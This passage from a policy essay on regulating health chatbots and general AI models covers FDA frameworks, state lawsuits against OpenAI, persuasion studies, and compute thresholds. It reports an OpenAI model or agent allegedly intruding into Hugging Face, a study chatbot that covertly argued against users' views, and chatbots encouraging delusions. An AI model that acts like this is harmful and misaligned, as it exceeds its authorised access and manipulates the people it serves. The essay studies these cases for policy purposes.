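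The first three steps fit the matrix well, because each removes a clinician who might catch an error. The fourth adds a danger that the matrix leaves out, because each extra condition makes diagnosis more complex and gives the software more chances to miss a second illness. The members wanted a very high standard of evidence for that version. A general chatbot covers far more conditions and can reach the same users without any of that evidence if its developer declares no medical purpose.

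The committee also discussed reminders that a chatbot is not human. One member, Tom Maddox, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias and that regulators may have to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that again uses two axes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes them as how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The second axis measures stakes, but the first is closer to autonomy than to influence, so a chatbot that only talks could rank low on it however closely people follow its advice. The Chamber supports the two-axis structure but asks the FDA to exclude tools that are not legally devices, which would still let developers use a disclaimer to keep their tools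 outside the framework.

The details are far from settled. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### The state lawsuits over ChatGPT

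On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts, mainly under consumer protection law. This approach avoids the question of purpose because the states don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a medical device. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and helping with violence and suicide or failing to discourage them. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

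OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In a longer statement, it conceded that "no system can be perfect" and asked for industry-wide policies (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

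The lawsuits can address the gap between what a developer claims and what its product does, which the matrix cannot. But they come after the injuries, and the courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. They also concern what OpenAI told the public, so a company could respond by making more modest claims in its advertising and lengthening its disclaimer, without changing the medical answers.

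### Whether "inform" is a safe label for conversation

The best evidence on whether conversation prompts near-term action, which N12's lowest level rules out, comes from experiments on persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The last experiment measured a near-term action by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity minutes after the conversation. In conversations that typically lasted ten minutes, professional canvassers raised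 the average gift by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The researchers attribute most of the AI's advantage to the volume of its claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they forced it to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing inaccurate ones. These findings count against any rule that relies on users to judge what they read.

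Language models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though this is a weaker comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports this result from two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

An AI has much less influence when the subject seldom comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no measure of support for a specific payment, the open conversation had an effect of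 about 21 percentage points, while the covert chatbot's effect was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

The main reason for the small effect was lack of exposure. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and the share reached 60% by the end. Even if the whole effect came from those users, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, so lack of exposure doesn't fully explain why the effect was small.

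A health question differs from both conditions. The user raises the subject, so exposure is certain, but nobody has told the chatbot to push a view. In the closest comparison, a smaller test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or covertly favorable. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This effect lies between the covert and overt results.

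None of these experiments measured what people do after medical advice, but they show that text alone can change beliefs and prompt action. That is enough to reject "inform" as a developer's default label for conversation. In the first three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading somewhat reduces the concern about elections that are months away, but not about urgent decisions such as whether to go to the hospital tonight.

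A regulator could instead rate a health chatbot by the strongest kind of answer it regularly gives. The developer would sample real conversations, with names removed, and count how many contain a diagnosis or advice about seeking care. To measure influence, the developer could randomly vary where a warning appears in the answer and later ask users whether they saw a doctor.

### Harm without a supported decision

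A model can increase harm without influencing anyone's decision. Suppose 1,000 criminals have already decided to attack hospitals' computers, and 1% would succeed without a model's help and 3% with it. If each successful attack does $2 million in damage, the model adds 20 successful attacks and $40 million in damage. It has no influence on the decision to attack, so the relevant quantity is how much it raises the chance of success.

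Accuracy also increases harm when a criminal uses the model. The victims are safer when the model's code fails, but in the formula for expected harm, damage starts with a wrong output. Tests that reward correct answers would therefore favor the more dangerous model. Human review doesn't protect the victims either, because the attacker is the person reviewing the output.

In other cases, nobody wants the attack. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from state attorneys general, concerns a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The officials described the intrusion as the work of an OpenAI model or agent and told OpenAI to preserve its records. Influence is total, as with other agents' actions. But nobody had declared breaking into another company as a use, so a regulator who started from declared uses would have had no stakes to rate. Bernard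 and Hendrix note that the October suits also cite the incident, and that Iowa's has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents.

With delusions, the harm can build more slowly. A chatbot that agrees with a paranoid user every night for two months may do serious damage even if no single message prompts a decision. A regulator who rated each answer separately could find them all harmless.

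### Thresholds for models and developers

Lawmakers have begun to regulate general-purpose models without considering how much their outputs influence decisions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the label, and the European Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold that is as capable or has a comparable impact.

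California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times higher than Europe's, at 10²⁶ operations. It reserves the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed Europe's threshold but not California's. A company with $200 million in revenue and a much larger model would have full duties in Europe but only the lighter ones in California. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also combine compute with revenue.

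Both measures have the great advantage of being hard to relabel. A developer can't train a large model with little computing power, and accountants already audit the developer's revenue. A regulator also knows both numbers before anyone has used the model.

Neither the computing used to train a model nor its developer's revenue directly measures how dangerous the model is. Better training methods let later models do more with the same computing, and a developer can make a small model more capable by training it on a large one's answers. Revenue indicates which developers can afford the duties, but a start-up's model can be just as useful to a criminal as a rich company's.

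California's law is also narrowly targeted. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In the invented example of the health chatbot, 300 people a week delay urgent treatment, which adds up to more than 15,000 a year. The law's central duty would not cover them, because each delay is a separate incident.

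### The case for each target

People who want to regulate uses of a model argue that harm depends on what someone does with it. The same model can write poems and rank chemotherapy drugs, but only the second use needs a clinical study. Regulators of medicine, credit and housing already know the dangers in their fields. They also argue that a tool with no medical purpose should not carry a medical device's costs, which is the point of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's request. At the FDA's meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, argued that the agency's existing rules cover the main risks of low-risk wellness tools.

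Those who want to regulate models reply that a model's dangerous abilities exist before anyone chooses a use for them. A model that can find flaws in hospital software brings that ability to every product built on it, and criminals who use it will not declare their purpose. Testing one model thoroughly also costs less than having 10,000 businesses test it badly.

Others would regulate the developer because a company's conduct matters more than any one model. The company decides how much to spend on safety, whether to delay a release, and how to guard models it uses only internally. The states follow this reasoning in their complaints, where they accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next with too little testing and of breaking a pledge to devote more computing to safety research. Company-wide duties also continue when a new model replaces the old one, which may happen several times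 a year.

All three are right about some harms, so it would be a mistake to rely on only one kind of rule. A rule for uses is suited to bad medical advice, a rule for models to hacking assistance, and a rule for developers to poor security.

### A scheme with two layers

A regulator could combine them by giving the model one tier and each deployment a separate tier. The model's tier would depend on its capability, as measured by tests of abilities such as hacking. The regulator would use compute only to decide which models need testing. Each deployment's tier would depend on influence and stakes, as in the matrix. Company-wide duties, such as security and incident reporting, would depend on the model's tier. The table applies the scheme to four cases.

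| Case | Matrix alone | Model's tier | Deployment's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot tells a patient to stay home | Not covered, because of the disclaimer | Does little to prevent it | High, if such questions are common |
| General chatbot helps to write an attack on a hospital | Not covered | High, if the model is good at hacking | Does little to prevent it |
| Small, weak model chooses chemotherapy | Category IV | Low | High |
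| Large model suggests names for a pet | Not covered | High, because of what else it can do | Low |

Each layer covers cases that the other misses. The scheme also spares the developer of the pet-name app from testing the model, because somebody else would already have tested it.

Different parties hold the information the layers need. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, what the model can do and which safeguards it has added. A hospital knows who reads the output, what other evidence they have and how patients fare afterwards, so neither can do the other's assessment. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines companies that adapt a general model to one medical task under EU device law. These companies must identify and reduce the product's risks, but the model's general capabilities fit poorly with a process built around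 a defined purpose. A developer should therefore have to give its business customers the model's test results and known failures.

Unless their responsibilities are clear, technology companies and the organizations deploying their AI could blame each other. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, told the FDA's advisers that the deploying organizations usually bear the liability, because technology companies have nothing like doctors' malpractice arrangements. He wanted regulators to define intended use and risk at every level, from the general model to the clinical product.

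Updates make the division harder. When Health in ChatGPT launched widely, free users got one model and paying users got another that OpenAI called its strongest for health questions, according to SiliconANGLE. A regulator that tested only the paid model would learn little about the advice that free users receive. A hospital has the same problem when a supplier replaces the model in the hospital's software. The hospital would need advance notice and the option to keep the old version until it had repeated its tests.

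The scheme must also cover users who change a system's purpose. If a clinic starts using a general chatbot to decide which patients to see first, it has created a new deployment and should take on the duties that come with it. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, an organization that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes over the provider's obligations. The clinic might not realize it has taken on these duties, so the developer should have to tell business customers which uses would trigger them.

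That solution doesn't work for a person at home. Nobody can expect a breathless man to assess his own chatbot, so responsibility for common private uses should return to the developer. A disclaimer should not remove that responsibility when the developer knows what people are doing. OpenAI got its figure of 230 million weekly health users by analyzing conversations, so it can evidently detect and count such uses. Once a high-stakes use passes a set number of people, the law could treat it as the developer's own deployment, whatever the terms of service say. A developer might stop counting in response, so the law would also have to require the count.

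Without an exception for rare uses, the rule would again require the developer to test everything the model can do. It also fails for models that anyone can download, because their developers have no conversations to analyze and cannot withdraw a copy that somebody has already changed. The regulator's only good opportunity to act on those models is before release, and the capability tests have to cover what users could do after removing the safeguards.
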